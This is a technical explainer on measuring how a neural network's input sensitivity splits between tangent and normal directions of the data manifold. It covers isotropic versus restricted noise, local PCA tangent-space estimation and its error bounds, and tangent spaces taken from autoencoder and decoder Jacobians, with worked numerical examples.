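The response is half tangent and half normal when R = (d − k)/k, which is about 101 in the digit example. For the response to be at least 90 per cent normal, R must be at most a ninth of that value, or about 11. At R = 1,000, the network is so sensitive to tangent displacements that the response is 91 per cent tangent, even though the noise is 99 per cent normal.

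The break-even value (d − k)/k varies greatly between datasets and is uncertain because k is uncertain. The table uses the range of dimension estimates from the first section.

| Dataset | d | k | Break-even R |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 10 to 150 | 77 to 4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 13 to 34 | 235 to 89 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 26 to 59 | 5,790 to 2,550 |

For large photographs, the second premise is fairly safe unless the network strongly favours tangent directions. For MNIST, the response of a network with R = 20 would be mostly normal if k = 10 and mostly tangent if k = 150.

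The conclusion requires a separate measurement of s, because isotropic noise measures only the total squared sensitivity across all directions. Suppose one network has a mean squared sensitivity of 1 in each of the 1,024 directions, and another has 102.4 in each of the ten tangent directions and zero in all the others. Both have ‖J‖²_F = 1,024, so noise with σ = 0.1 gives an expected squared response of 10.24 for both. Yet the first network is equally sensitive to tangent and normal directions, while the second does not respond to a small step off the manifold.

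### What changes at finite noise levels

So far, the noise has been small enough for the Jacobian to predict the response. Rajput puts the error of this approximation at order σ⁴ when the Jacobian does not change too quickly with the input. The constant in front of σ⁴ can grow with the square of the dimension, so the error may not be negligible next to a response of order σ².

Let t be one of the ten tangent coordinates, let n be the vector of all 1,014 normal ones, and let

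f = t + 0.05‖n‖².

On the manifold, n = 0 and the gradient is purely tangent, so s = 1. With σ = 0.1, the linear term contributes σ² = 0.01 to the expected squared response, and the quadratic term contributes 0.05² × σ⁴ × 1,014 × 1,016, or about 0.26. Normal displacement therefore causes 96 per cent of the total, even though the normal component of the Jacobian is zero. Its share falls to 20 per cent at σ = 0.01 and to 0.3 per cent at σ = 0.001. To check whether the linear term dominates, one can halve σ and see whether the mean squared response falls to a quarter.

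Many image classifiers use piecewise-linear units, which divide the input space into regions. The network is exactly linear within each region, so the Jacobian is constant until noise carries the input across a boundary. Novak and colleagues counted boundary crossings along paths through input space and found that, after training, boundaries were sparser around the training points than elsewhere, so the linear approximation probably holds over longer distances near the data than at random locations.

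The manifold's curvature also adds to the distance from the manifold, but only a little in the digit example. If the radius of curvature is 1, a tangent step of 0.32 ends about 0.05 off the surface, while the normal part of the noise moves the input 3.18 away from it. *Kernel Two-Sample Tests for Manifold Data* (2021) points out that σ can be at most of the order of γ/√d to keep this distance below a chosen length γ. For γ = 1, that is about 0.03 for the digits and 0.003 for an ImageNet photograph. The same σ therefore moves a large image much further off the manifold than a small one.

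Large noise can also move the input closer to a different part of the manifold, where the tangent directions and the correct label may be different. The total length of the noise doesn't predict this risk well. Suppose a second sheet of the manifold runs parallel to the first at a distance of 1. The input ends up closer to the second sheet only if the noise component toward that sheet exceeds 0.5. With σ = 0.1, that is five standard deviations and happens about once in 3.5 million draws, even though the noise vector is more than three times as long as the gap between the sheets. With σ = 0.5, it happens in about one draw in six.

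### Noise restricted to the tangent space

If the tangent space is known, noise restricted to it measures the tangent part directly. This noise is a sum of k orthonormal vectors that span the tangent space, weighted by independent Gaussian numbers with variance σ². It has the same distribution as P_T ε, and for small σ the expected squared response is σ²‖J P_T‖²_F. Dividing this by the expected squared response to isotropic noise with the same σ gives s.

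The same restriction can be used in training. *Staying on the Manifold* (Jacobsen, Gegenfurtner and Arvanitidis, 2025) compares isotropic and tangent noise for a network that already fits its labels. To leading order, isotropic noise adds a penalty proportional to σ²‖∇f‖² at each training point, while tangent noise penalises only the tangent part of the gradient. Tangent noise therefore does not push the network to become less sensitive in normal directions.

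Tangent noise still leaves a curved manifold when the steps are large. Jacobsen and colleagues tested two alternatives that stay on it. One follows a geodesic, the curved counterpart of a straight line, in the direction of the tangent noise and for the same length. The other takes many small random steps along the surface. They trained small networks on functions defined on six two-dimensional surfaces in three-dimensional space and chose the best noise level for each method.

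The differences were clearest on the Swiss roll, a sheet rolled up so that separate layers lie close together. Relative to training without noise, the test error was 1.00 with isotropic noise, 0.62 with tangent noise, 0.47 with geodesic noise and 0.46 with random steps along the surface. On the other five surfaces, the differences were no larger than the standard errors. Two of the three directions are tangent, so isotropic noise is mostly tangent here, and these results are therefore evidence about curvature and neighbouring layers. Jacobsen and colleagues expect larger effects in high dimensions but did not test this.

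Restricting a perturbation to a subspace also changes how large it must be to alter a classifier's decision. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) studies the shortest perturbation within a random subspace of dimension q that changes the predicted class. For a linear classifier, it is about √(d/q) times as long as the shortest unrestricted one. This follows from the k/d result with the roles reversed, since the subspace is now random and the vector, here the gradient, is fixed. The subspace contains on average a fraction q/d of the gradient's squared length, and the required distance is inversely proportional to the square root of that fraction.

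For a linear boundary between two classes, the factor is instead 1/√s, because the tangent space is not random relative to a trained network. With d = 1,024, a random ten-dimensional subspace gives a factor of about 10, while a ten-dimensional tangent space with s = 0.09 gives 3.3. The two factors are equal when R = 1.

Fawzi and colleagues prove similar bounds for nonlinear classifiers whose decision boundary is flat enough. The boundary's radius of curvature must be at least 5d/q times its distance from the input. That is more than 500 times the distance for a ten-dimensional subspace and more than 5,000 times for a single random direction. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the predicted distances matched the measured ones in the image classifiers that Fawzi and colleagues tested.

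### Restricted noise in hidden layers

Kang and colleagues use the noise-based gradient estimates from the previous section to train networks without backpropagation, as a possible model of learning in the brain. They restrict the noise to the leading principal components of each hidden layer's activity and update these components during training.

This subspace is the same for all images, so the tangent space at any one image can be much smaller. For example, points on a circle vary in two principal components, but each point has only one tangent direction, so the global subspace also contains the normal direction. A Jacobian can therefore lie mostly in the global subspace without lying mostly in the local tangent spaces.

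The previous section gave the expected squared cosine between the estimated and true gradients as n/(n + d + 1) for isotropic noise and sn/(n + k + 1) for restricted noise. Here d is the number of units in the layer, k is the number of components kept, and s is the fraction of the gradient's squared norm that lies in the subspace they span.

Both formulas follow from the sampling error. After n noise samples ξ₁, …, ξₙ, the estimated gradient is the true gradient g multiplied by the average of the matrices ξᵢξᵢᵀ. For isotropic noise, this average approaches a multiple of the identity, so the estimate approaches a multiple of g. The sampling error adds a random vector whose expected squared length is (d + 1)/n times that of this multiple. If we treat this error as perpendicular to g, the squared cosine is 1/(1 + (d + 1)/n), which is the first formula. For restricted noise, the ratio is only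 (k + 1)/n, but the estimate approaches the projected gradient, whose squared cosine with g is s, and this gives the second formula.

We can check the approximation against the exact result for a single isotropic sample. With one sample, the estimate points along the noise vector or directly against it, and its squared cosine with g has a Beta(1/2, (d − 1)/2) distribution. *High-Probability Guarantees for Random Zeroth-Order Gradient Descent on Smooth Functions* (2026) proves this one-direction case. The exact mean is 1/d, and the approximation gives 1/(d + 2).

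The first layer of Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network has 16,384 units, and they keep 512 components. Suppose half of the squared gradient lies in the subspace spanned by these components, so s = 0.5. After 100 samples, the expected squared cosine is 0.006 for isotropic noise and 0.082 for restricted noise, or angles of about 86° and 73°. The two values become equal after about 15,400 samples. At the default rate of one feedback update every five batches, the training run has about 15,600 updates.

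The size of the estimate also matters. Kang and colleagues give both kinds of noise the same total variance, so restricted noise is stronger in each direction it uses. The component of its estimate along the true gradient is (d/k)s times as long as that of the isotropic estimate, or 16 times in this example. The researchers report that raising the learning rate to compensate often destabilised training with isotropic noise.

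On CIFAR-10, restricted noise gave substantially higher test accuracy than isotropic noise and came close to backpropagation's accuracy. This advantage persisted over a wide range of update frequencies. Restricted noise also gave better-aligned gradient estimates early in training and in the lower layers, while isotropic noise sometimes matched or slightly exceeded that alignment later in training when updates were frequent, as the formulas predict.

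For ImageNet, Kang and colleagues used AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. They kept 2,048 components for its first layer, which has 193,600 units. Carrying the output error directly to every layer worked poorly at this scale, so they passed it back one layer at a time. Restricted noise again beat isotropic noise but still did worse than backpropagation. Isotropic noise sometimes produced better-aligned gradients here, so alignment cannot explain the result. They point instead to the larger steps that restricted noise produces along the true gradient.

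These comparisons change both the number and the choice of directions. Kang and colleagues kept the number at 32 when they perturbed the weights of a recurrent network with 128 hidden units, using either principal components of the hidden activity or a fixed random subspace. The principal components gave better performance on a memory task, so the choice of directions matters, not just their number.

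In Kang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network, training concentrated the Jacobian in the leading components of the activity, but capturing a given share of the Jacobian's squared norm took substantially more components than capturing the same share of the activity's variance. They give two reasons for this difference. First, the weights reflect all the activity the layer produced during training, while the components describe only its current activity. Second, the later layers also determine how strongly each component affects the output, so a component with little variance can have a large effect. A subspace that contains 90 per cent of the variance can therefore miss much more than 10 per cent of the squared sensitivity.

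## Estimating tangent spaces from nearest neighbours

Splitting a Jacobian requires a basis U of the tangent space at each input. Nobody knows the true manifold of a real dataset, so researchers must estimate the basis. The standard method, local principal component analysis (local PCA), takes an input's nearest neighbours in the dataset and finds the directions in which they vary most. It works well when the neighbours are close and nearly free of noise, but in collections of photographs even the nearest ones are usually far away. An error of a few degrees in the estimated directions can spoil the split.

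### Local PCA step by step

The method has four steps:

1. Find all data points within a radius r of the input, or a fixed number n of nearest neighbours.
2. Subtract the neighbours' mean x̄ from each of them.
3. Form the d × d covariance matrix C = (1/n) Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(xᵢ − x̄)ᵀ.
4. Keep the k eigenvectors of C with the largest eigenvalues as the columns of U. They are perpendicular unit vectors, so P_T = UUᵀ.

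In step 1, *Curvature of high-dimensional data* (2025) fixes the radius, while *Gradient Descent on Point Clouds and Applications in Learned Operator Correction* (2026) fixes the number of neighbours.

Suppose five points lie on the unit circle at angles of −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1 and 0.2 radians from the rightmost point. Their variance is 0.0198 vertically and 0.00007 horizontally, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The leading eigenvector of their covariance matrix is therefore vertical, which is the correct tangent direction at the rightmost point. The horizontal variance comes entirely from the curvature of the circle.

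For a CIFAR-10 image, C has 9.4 million entries. Its eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of the n × d matrix of centred neighbours, and finding them through the singular value decomposition of that matrix takes less computation than decomposing C directly.

The tangent space is estimated only at the data points. For an input between them or off the manifold, *Gradient Descent on Point Clouds and Applications in Learned Operator Correction* averages the projectors of nearby data points. This adds an error that depends on how quickly the tangent space rotates from one data point to the next. The average is generally not a projector, so to split a Jacobian, one would project onto the span of the average's k leading eigenvectors.

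### Choosing k and the number of neighbours

If k is unknown, we can estimate it from the eigenvalues of C. One method is to find a gap, where the sorted eigenvalues drop sharply. (A later section covers data with no such gap.) The other is to use a threshold. Lim, Oberhauser and Nanda (2021), in *Tangent Space and Dimension Estimation with the Wasserstein Distance*, choose the smallest k for which the remaining eigenvalues sum to at most a fraction η of the total.

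The gap rule and the threshold rule can disagree badly in high dimensions. Suppose k = 10, d = 3,072, and the neighbours evenly fill a flat ten-dimensional ball of radius r = 1. Their variance in each tangent direction is r²/(k + 2), or 0.083. Noise with σ = 0.01 adds 0.0001 in every direction. The eigenvalues drop by a factor of more than 800 after the tenth, so the gap rule gives the right dimension. But over all 3,072 directions the noise makes up 27 per cent of the total variance, so a rule that keeps 95 per cent of the variance would return a dimension of about 2,500. This calculation assumes enough neighbours to determine the eigenvalues accurately. Lim and colleagues prove that the threshold rule finds the right dimension if η is below 1/(2d) and there is much less noise than in this example. For CIFAR-10, this bound on η means keeping more than 99.98 per cent of the variance. Larger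 values of η can also work, but the proof does not cover them.

Estimating k tangent directions takes at least k + 1 neighbours, because n points span at most n − 1 dimensions after centring. Kaslovsky and Meyer (2018) point out in *Non-Asymptotic Analysis of Tangent Space Perturbation* that k + 1 points in general position are also enough on a flat, noise-free manifold. For a reliable covariance matrix, they cite a requirement of the order of k log k points. Noise raises the number further. Their own theorem assumes more than 4(√(d − k) + ξ) neighbours when most directions are normal, where ξ is a constant that sets the confidence level. With ξ = 2, that is about 230 neighbours for a CIFAR-10 image with k = 10.

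### The trade-off between noise and curvature

A neighbourhood can be too small or too large. If noise moves each point a distance w off the manifold, the direction to a neighbour at distance r is wrong by about w/r radians, which is a large error when r is small. The error from curvature grows with r. If the radius of curvature is ρ, the manifold departs from the tangent space by about r²/(2ρ) at distance r, an angle of about r/(2ρ) radians.

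The sum of the two angles is smallest at r = √(2wρ), where it equals √(2w/ρ). Even at this radius, noise of half a per cent of the radius of curvature gives an error of 0.1 radians, or 5.7°. This figure is pessimistic because it is calculated as if the errors of different neighbours all tilted the estimate the same way. When the neighbours surround the point, many of these errors cancel.

The theory uses similar radii. Lim and colleagues require r to be at least √(2wτ), where τ is the manifold's reach, the largest distance from the manifold within which every point has a single nearest point on it. A circle's reach is its radius, and the reach of two parallel sheets is at most half the gap between them. *Estimation of Local Geometric Structure on Manifolds from Noisy Data* (Aizenbud and Sober, 2025) starts from a neighbourhood of radius √(wτ).

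Choosing the best radius this way requires knowing the noise level and the curvature, both of which may vary across the dataset. *Principal Curvatures Estimation with Applications to Single Cell Data* (2025) adapts the neighbourhood size to each point using a bound on a ratio, but only for surfaces in three-dimensional space.

### Kaslovsky and Meyer's error bound

Kaslovsky and Meyer work out how much of the error cancels. They assume that the manifold is quadratic near the point, that the neighbours lie evenly over a ball of radius r in the tangent space, and that Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ affects every coordinate. If P̂_T is the estimated projector, then, leaving out constants that depend on the confidence level and small-sample corrections,

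‖P̂_T − P_T‖_F ≤ 2√2 B / (G√n)

where

B = C₁r³ + σ√(k(d − k)) · [σ + r/√(k + 2) + √C₂ r²/((k + 2)√(2(k + 4)))]

G = r²/(k + 2) − C₂r⁴/(2(k + 2)²(k + 4)) − σ²(√k + √(d − k)).

The left-hand side measures the angles between the true and estimated tangent spaces. For k = 1, it is √2 times the sine of the angle between the two lines. C₁ and C₂ depend on the curvature. For a sphere of radius ρ, C₂ is 2k/ρ².

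B covers chance correlations between the neighbours' tangent positions and their normal displacements. If the neighbours on the left lie too high and those on the right too low, the fitted plane tilts. These correlations shrink as the number of neighbours grows, which explains the factor 1/√n.

G is the gap between the variance in a tangent direction, r²/(k + 2), and the variance that curvature and noise can contribute in normal directions. When G is small, even a weak correlation tilts the plane substantially. When G reaches zero, the bound no longer rules out PCA picking a normal direction instead of a tangent one.

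For some manifolds, G is negative at every radius. As a function of r², it is a downward-opening parabola, and it is positive somewhere only if its discriminant is positive. This gives the condition that Kaslovsky and Meyer call the geometric uncertainty principle:

C₂σ² < (k + 4) / (2(√k + √(d − k))).

For a sphere-like manifold with k = 10 and d = 1,024 (the size of Bordt and colleagues' digit images), the radius of curvature must exceed about 10σ, or about 1 when σ = 0.1. For k = 30 and d = 3,072, the radius must exceed about 15σ.

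Kaslovsky and Meyer regard this as a real limit because earlier work on recovering the topology of noisy manifolds arrived at an almost identical condition. For local PCA, however, the limit comes partly from how the result is proved. With unlimited neighbours, noise with equal variance σ² in all directions would add σ² to every eigenvalue of C and leave the eigenvectors unchanged.

### Experiments on choosing the scale

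Kaslovsky and Meyer tested the bound on a three-dimensional manifold in 20 dimensions, with 1.25 million points inside a ball of radius 1. On a flat manifold with noise level σ = 0.01, the error fell steadily as the neighbourhood grew. On a curved manifold without noise, the error rose until the estimated space contained a direction perpendicular to the true tangent space. With both noise and curvature, the error fell and then rose. The radius that minimised the bound was close to the best radius, and where the two differed, using the bound's radius added less than half a degree of error.

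They then tested the bound with wrong inputs, using four-dimensional manifolds in ten dimensions. A wrong noise level or wrong values for the smaller curvatures changed the recommended radius only slightly, while errors in the largest curvatures mattered more. Errors in the manifold's dimension, k, mattered most. When they tried values from 1 to 7 instead of the true 4, the recommended radius varied from nearly optimal to almost the size of the whole manifold. This sensitivity is a problem for image data, where k is uncertain. Estimates for MNIST range from about 10 to 150.

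Noise also makes it harder to find neighbours because it adds about σ²d to the squared distance between a data point and the clean point on the manifold. For a CIFAR-10 image with σ = 0.1, noise alone contributes a distance of 5.5, so a much smaller ball around the clean point would contain almost no data. Kaslovsky and Meyer subtract this contribution when converting distances in input space into distances along the tangent space. They also estimate the clean point by following the mean of the neighbours as the radius shrinks.

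### How much data is needed

More data points allow a smaller neighbourhood, which reduces the error due to curvature. In k dimensions, the distance to the nearest neighbours shrinks only as N^(−1/k) for a dataset of N points. The angle error of local PCA is proportional to this distance, so it also falls as N^(−1/k), up to a logarithmic factor. With k = 10, halving the error takes about 1,000 (2¹⁰) times as much data. If 60,000 images gave an error of 20°, reducing it to 5° would take about 63 billion images.

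In *Non-Asymptotic Rates for Manifold, Tangent Space and Curvature Estimation*, Aamari and Levrard (2017) prove that this rate is the best possible when the manifold is known only to have bounded curvature. If the manifold has β bounded derivatives, the best rate is N^(−(β−1)/k), and local PCA corresponds to β = 2. They reach the faster rates by fitting a polynomial of degree β − 1 to the neighbours instead of a flat plane. They also report that earlier analyses of PCA on smoother manifolds found rates between N^(−1/k) and N^(−2/k). At these rates, halving the error with k = 10 would take between 32 and 1,024 times as much data.

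Their results assume that

- the manifold has no edge and its reach is above a known minimum
- the density of the data on it has upper and lower limits
- the noise is perpendicular to the manifold and very small
- k and β are known.

The rate does not depend on the ambient dimension, but it does require a minimum reach. Without one, two parts of the manifold could pass arbitrarily close to each other in different directions, and no method could determine which part a point belongs to. Aamari and Levrard show that the expected sine of the angle error can then stay above 0.5 no matter how large the dataset is.

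Tangent spaces are harder to estimate when the noise does not shrink as the dataset grows. In this case, the error of Aizenbud and Sober's method falls at a rate of N^(−(β−1)/(2β+k)). The table shows how many times more data it takes to halve the error when k = 10.

| Bounded derivatives β | Very small noise | Noise of fixed size |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1,024 | 16,384 |
| 3 | 32 | 256 |
| 4 | 10 | 64 |
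| 5 | 6 | 32 |

Rates describe how the error shrinks, but not how large it is to begin with. Lim and colleagues give a guarantee with explicit constants for local PCA. If lengths are in units of the reach, the angle error is at most θ at a fraction q of the data points, with probability at least 1 − p, provided that

√(2w) ≤ r ≤ sin θ · φ_min / [(k + 2)^(3/2) · (928kφ_max + 192α)]

and

N r^k / log N ≥ 18,574(k + 2)³ · log(14dq/p) / (ω_k φ_min sin²θ).

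Here φ_min and φ_max are the lowest and highest densities of the data on the manifold, α limits how quickly the density changes, and ω_k is the volume of a k-dimensional ball of radius 1. The noise need not be perpendicular to the manifold and can vary from place to place.

For data spread evenly over a ten-dimensional sphere of radius 1 in 1,024 dimensions, the theorem requires about 4 × 10⁷⁹ points to guarantee an error of at most 5.7° at every point with 95 per cent confidence. Its constants are extremely conservative. Even for a circle in the plane, the formula gives 1.7 × 10¹⁵ points, though a few hundred random ones are enough, because a line joining two points within 0.1 radians (5.7°) of x on the circle is within 0.1 radians of the tangent at x. The theorem shows which quantities matter, but it cannot guarantee the accuracy of a tangent space estimated from any real image collection.

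Real data also tend to violate the assumption that the manifold has no edge. Aamari, Aaron and Levrard (2021) call this assumption very restrictive in *Minimax Boundary Estimation and Estimation with Boundary*. For example, a handwritten 6 can rotate only so far before it becomes a 9, so the manifold of 6s has an edge where that range ends. A point there has all its neighbours on one side, so the tilt that curvature causes in the estimated tangent space no longer cancels.

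### How an angle error corrupts the split

Suppose a network with one output changes at a rate of 1 in the true tangent direction u and at a rate of 10 in a normal direction n. If the estimated tangent direction is tilted by an angle θ towards n, it is û = u cos θ + n sin θ, and the measured response is

Jû = cos θ + 10 sin θ.

At θ = 5.7°, sin θ is 0.1, so the leaked normal response is 1, as large as the true tangent response. The measured rate is about 2 instead of 1, and its square is about 4 instead of 1. If the tilt is in the opposite direction, the two responses cancel and the network appears not to respond to tangent changes. Averaged over both cases, the squared response is about twice its true value.

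With many normal directions, the average effect depends on the per-direction ratio R. If each of the k estimated directions is tilted by θ towards random normal directions, the mean squared sensitivity per estimated tangent direction is R cos²θ + sin²θ, in units of the mean for a normal direction. The tangent sensitivity that the estimate misses is counted in the normal part. The table includes both effects for k = 10 and d = 1,024.

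| True R | Measured, 5.7° | Measured, 30° | Measured, 60° | Measured, 80° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.26 | 0.76 | 0.98 |
| 10 | 9.9 | 7.6 | 3.0 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 98 | 60 | 15 | 2.0 |

Random errors in the estimated tangent space pull the measured R towards 1. If the network is much more sensitive to tangent changes than to normal ones, local PCA will still detect this with an error of 30°, although it will understate the difference. Detecting much greater sensitivity to normal changes requires a far more accurate tangent estimate, because an error of θ prevents the measured R from falling much below sin²θ. With an error of 30°, even a network that ignored tangent changes completely would have a measured R of about 0.25.

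A wrong value of k has a similar effect. Suppose the true values are k = 10 and R = 100. If we keep 20 directions, 10 of them are normal, and the measured R falls to about 50. If we keep only 5, the other 5 tangent directions count as normal, and the measured R falls to about 67.

Actual errors are not random, however, because curvature tilts the estimate towards the directions in which the manifold bends. Other training images also lie along these directions, so training may have made the network unusually sensitive to changes in them. If so, the leakage is larger than the table suggests.

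Estimating the tangent space separately from each half of the neighbours gives a partial check. If the two estimates differ by 30°, at least one is off by 15° or more. Agreement is weaker evidence that the estimates are accurate, because both share the bias from curvature.

### Neighbours in pixel space

Image collections are too sparse for the neighbourhoods used in local PCA to be small. If N images lie evenly in a k-dimensional ball of radius 1, a ball containing n of them has a radius of about (n/N)^(1/k). MNIST has about 6,000 training images per digit, so with k = 10, a neighbourhood of 20 images has a radius of 0.57, more than half the radius of the whole class. For a CIFAR-10 class with 5,000 images and k = 32, a neighbourhood of 64 images has a radius of 0.87. Reducing the radius of a 20-image neighbourhood to 0.1 with k = 10 would take 200 billion images of a single digit.

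Distances between raw pixels add another difficulty. In a black image with a vertical white line one pixel wide and 20 pixels tall, moving the line one pixel to the right changes 40 pixels, and so does moving it ten pixels, so both shifted images are equally far from the original. The difference images for two successive one-pixel steps make an angle of 120°. This path through pixel space turns so sharply that the neighbours one pixel away give almost no information about the tangent direction. Blurring the image makes the path smoother, but it also changes the data and the manifold.

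In *Robust Tangent Space Estimation via Laplacian Eigenvector Gradient Orthogonalization*, Kohli, Robertson and colleagues (2025) tested local PCA on 8,100 photographs of two puppets, each rotating at its own speed, so the true dimension is 2. They scaled the pixel values to between 0 and 1, added random noise between −1 and 1 to each, and reduced the images to ten global principal components. With 14 neighbours per image, local PCA spread the variance over many of the ten directions, and a two-dimensional map built from its tangent spaces was unreadable. The noise was very strong, so the result does not show how local PCA would perform on clean photographs.

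### Using the whole dataset

Kohli and colleagues' method, LEGO, recovered the correct structure from the same noisy photographs. It links each data point to its neighbours and finds functions that change as little as possible between linked points. These functions are the low-frequency eigenvectors of a matrix called the graph Laplacian. At each point, LEGO estimates the gradients of these functions and takes their k leading directions as the tangent space.

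The method works because noise turns the manifold into a thin layer, and a function that varies across a thin layer must change quickly. On a strip of length 10 and thickness 0.1, the slowest variation along the strip has an eigenvalue of (π/10)², about 0.1, while the slowest variation across it has an eigenvalue of (π/0.1)², about 1,000. Roughly the first hundred eigenfunctions therefore vary only along the strip, so their gradients are tangent to it.

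In tests on a noisy Swiss roll with 10,700 points and part of a torus with 3,617, the error of local PCA grew rapidly with the noise, while LEGO's estimates remained reliable. LEGO needs enough functions to capture every tangent direction. The Swiss roll was much longer than it was wide, and its first 20 functions varied only along its length, so they missed the second direction. Kohli and colleagues do not establish how many functions are enough in general.

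*Estimation of Riemannian Quantities from Noisy Data via Density Derivatives* (2026) uses the density of the noisy data instead. The logarithm of this density falls off steeply in normal directions and changes little in tangent ones. On a flat manifold with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, the second derivative of the log-density is −1/σ² in every normal direction. For a k-dimensional manifold, the k eigenvectors of the log-density's Hessian with the largest eigenvalues (in the flat case, those closest to zero) therefore estimate the tangent space. On a two-dimensional torus in three dimensions, the angle error stayed well below 45° for σ up to 0.5, and the method still worked with only 300 points.

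### Reducing the need for neighbours

Fitting a curved surface to the neighbours removes much of the error due to curvature. The usual procedure starts from local PCA and fits a polynomial over the estimated tangent space. Aizenbud and Sober point out that a tilted starting estimate biases this fit, because noise that is symmetric about the manifold is no longer symmetric about the fitted surface when measured along tilted axes. They therefore use the tangent space of each fit as the starting point for the next. But a quadratic fit has 66 coefficients for each normal direction when k = 10 and 496 when k = 30. It needs at least that many neighbours, which makes the neighbourhood larger again.

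For images, one can estimate some tangent directions without any neighbours by shifting or rotating an image slightly and subtracting the original, as in the moving-digit example. *On Data-Augmentation and Consistency-Based Semi-Supervised Learning* (2021) traces the use of such derivatives in classifiers back to work from 1998. Bengio and colleagues' review lends some support to this choice of directions. They describe networks that learned tangent directions from digits and other images, with no transformations specified in advance, and note that the learned directions resemble small shifts and rotations.

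Known transformations rarely cover the whole tangent space. Shifts, rotation, scaling and shearing give only about half a dozen directions, and differences in handwriting add others. The squared sensitivity to the known directions is therefore a lower bound on the tangent part of ‖J‖²_F. If this bound is a large share of ‖J‖²_F, we can safely conclude that the network responds mainly to tangent changes. A small share is inconclusive, because the rest of ‖J‖²_F may come from either normal directions or tangent directions that the known transformations miss.

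A program that generates images from parameters solves the neighbour problem. A fixed dataset needs exponentially many samples because it must cover the whole manifold densely enough for every point to have close neighbours. If one can instead generate new images as close as desired to a chosen one, on the order of k log k images are enough at each point. *Improving Clean Accuracy via a Tangent-Space Perspective on Adversarial Training* (2024) uses a related approach for real images, with a trained decoder in place of the unknown generating process.

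### PCA and classifier gradients

Some studies of classifiers apply PCA to the whole dataset instead of to local neighbourhoods. *Persistent Classification* (2024) projects the gradients of a digit classifier onto principal components of the full dataset and divides the gradient's length by that of its projection. This ratio is 1/√s for the chosen subspace, so a value of 2 means that a quarter of the gradient's squared length lies within it. Like Kang and colleagues' hidden-layer subspaces, a global subspace can include directions that are normal to the manifold at a particular image. *Explaining high-dimensional text classifiers* (2023) warns that its own use of PCA can make this error when the data are curved, mistaking directions off the manifold for directions along it.

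*On-Manifold Projected Gradient Descent* (2023) is closer to the local approach. It computes tangent vectors for each class directly from the data in input space and, like LEGO, uses functions defined over the whole dataset to do so. It then uses these vectors to construct images that lie on their class's manifold but that the classifier gets wrong.

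## Tangent spaces from autoencoders and other decoders

Local PCA needs close neighbours, which most photographs lack. An autoencoder instead learns from the whole dataset. Its encoder turns an image x into a list of numbers z, called the latent code, and its decoder turns z back into an image. Both are differentiable, so the derivatives of either can be used to estimate the tangent space at any image. The decoder's derivatives give the exact tangent space of the surface it generates, but the real data may lie on a different surface.

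### Contractive autoencoders

In 2011, Rifai, Dauphin and colleagues, in *The Manifold Tangent Classifier*, took tangent directions from an encoder. For each training image, their contractive autoencoder minimises

L(x, g(h(x))) + λ‖J_h(x)‖²_F,

where h is the encoder, g is the decoder, L is the reconstruction error, J_h is the encoder's input Jacobian and λ sets the strength of the penalty. They also penalise differences between the Jacobian at x and at noisy copies of x, so that the estimated tangent space changes slowly from place to place.

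The penalty on J_h discourages sensitivity equally in all directions. *A Generative Process for Sampling Contractive Auto-Encoders* (2012) explains that the reconstruction error counteracts this penalty only along the manifold, where the encoder has to distinguish one image from another. Sensitivity to normal directions shrinks because it adds to the penalty without helping to reconstruct any training image.

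Rifai and colleagues then apply a singular value decomposition (SVD) to J_h, which gives perpendicular input directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the encoder responds to a unit step in that direction. They keep the directions whose singular values exceed a cut-off. Bengio and colleagues note that for an exact low-dimensional model such as PCA, the singular values in normal directions are exactly zero. Contractive autoencoders have many tiny nonzero singular values, so the number of tangent directions depends on the cut-off.

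The length of the latent code does not determine the number of tangent directions either. For MNIST, Rifai and colleagues used 2,000 units per layer for images of 784 pixels. They chose 15 tangent directions because that number gave the best classifier in their tests.

Their evidence that the directions are correct is indirect. On CIFAR-10, the directions appear to change parts of objects. When a nearest-neighbour classifier could move each image along its estimated tangent plane before measuring distances, its accuracy with 1,000 training images rose from 86.9 to 88.7 per cent on MNIST and from 25.4 to 26.5 per cent on CIFAR-10. Penalising a neural network's squared response to the 15 directions, which is ‖J P_T‖²_F for the estimated tangent space, reduced its error on MNIST from 1.04 to 0.81 per cent. These gains suggest that moving along the estimated directions rarely changes the class,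 but they do not measure the angle between the estimated and true tangent spaces.

### The columns of a decoder's Jacobian

Suppose a decoder g turns k latent numbers into d pixel values. Changing one latent number z_i at unit rate moves the output along a curve on the decoder's surface, with velocity equal to column i of the decoder's Jacobian J_g. If all the latent numbers change at once, the chain rule gives the velocity J_g z′(t), a linear combination of the columns. The columns therefore span the tangent space of the surface, as long as none of them is a linear combination of the others.

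Take the decoder g(z₁, z₂) = (z₁, z₂, z₁z₂). At z = (1, 2), the output is (1, 2, 2) and the columns of J_g are (1, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 1). They are not perpendicular, because their dot product is 2. A QR decomposition keeps the direction of (1, 0, 2) and subtracts from (0, 1, 1) its component in that direction, which leaves (−0.4, 1, 0.2). Scaling both vectors to length one gives

u₁ = (1, 0, 2)/√5 and u₂ = (−2, 5, 1)/√30.

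With these as the columns of U, the projector P_T = UUᵀ has rows (2, −2, 2)/6, (−2, 5, 1)/6 and (2, 1, 5)/6.

If a classifier has gradient (3, 0, 0) at this point, its tangent part is (1, −1, 1), and the tangent share is s = 3/9, or about 0.33. Using the raw columns instead of u₁ and u₂ would give responses of 3 and 0. Their squares sum to 9, which equals the squared length of the gradient, so the share would wrongly be 1.

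An SVD of J_g gives the perpendicular unit vectors (2, 1, 5)/√30 and (1, −2, 0)/√5, with singular values √6 and 1. These vectors produce the same P_T. The SVD also ranks the directions by how far the output moves per unit of latent change. If one latent number barely affects the decoder's output, its column of J_g is almost zero. A QR decomposition would scale that column to length one and add a meaningless direction to the tangent space. With an SVD, the direction has a tiny singular value and can be dropped.

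However, a direction with a small singular value can still be meaningful. If the second latent number in the example were measured in units a hundredth as large, its column would be (0, 0.01, 0.01). The tangent space would be the same, but the smaller singular value would fall from 1 to about 0.011, so a cut-off of 0.1 would discard a true tangent direction.

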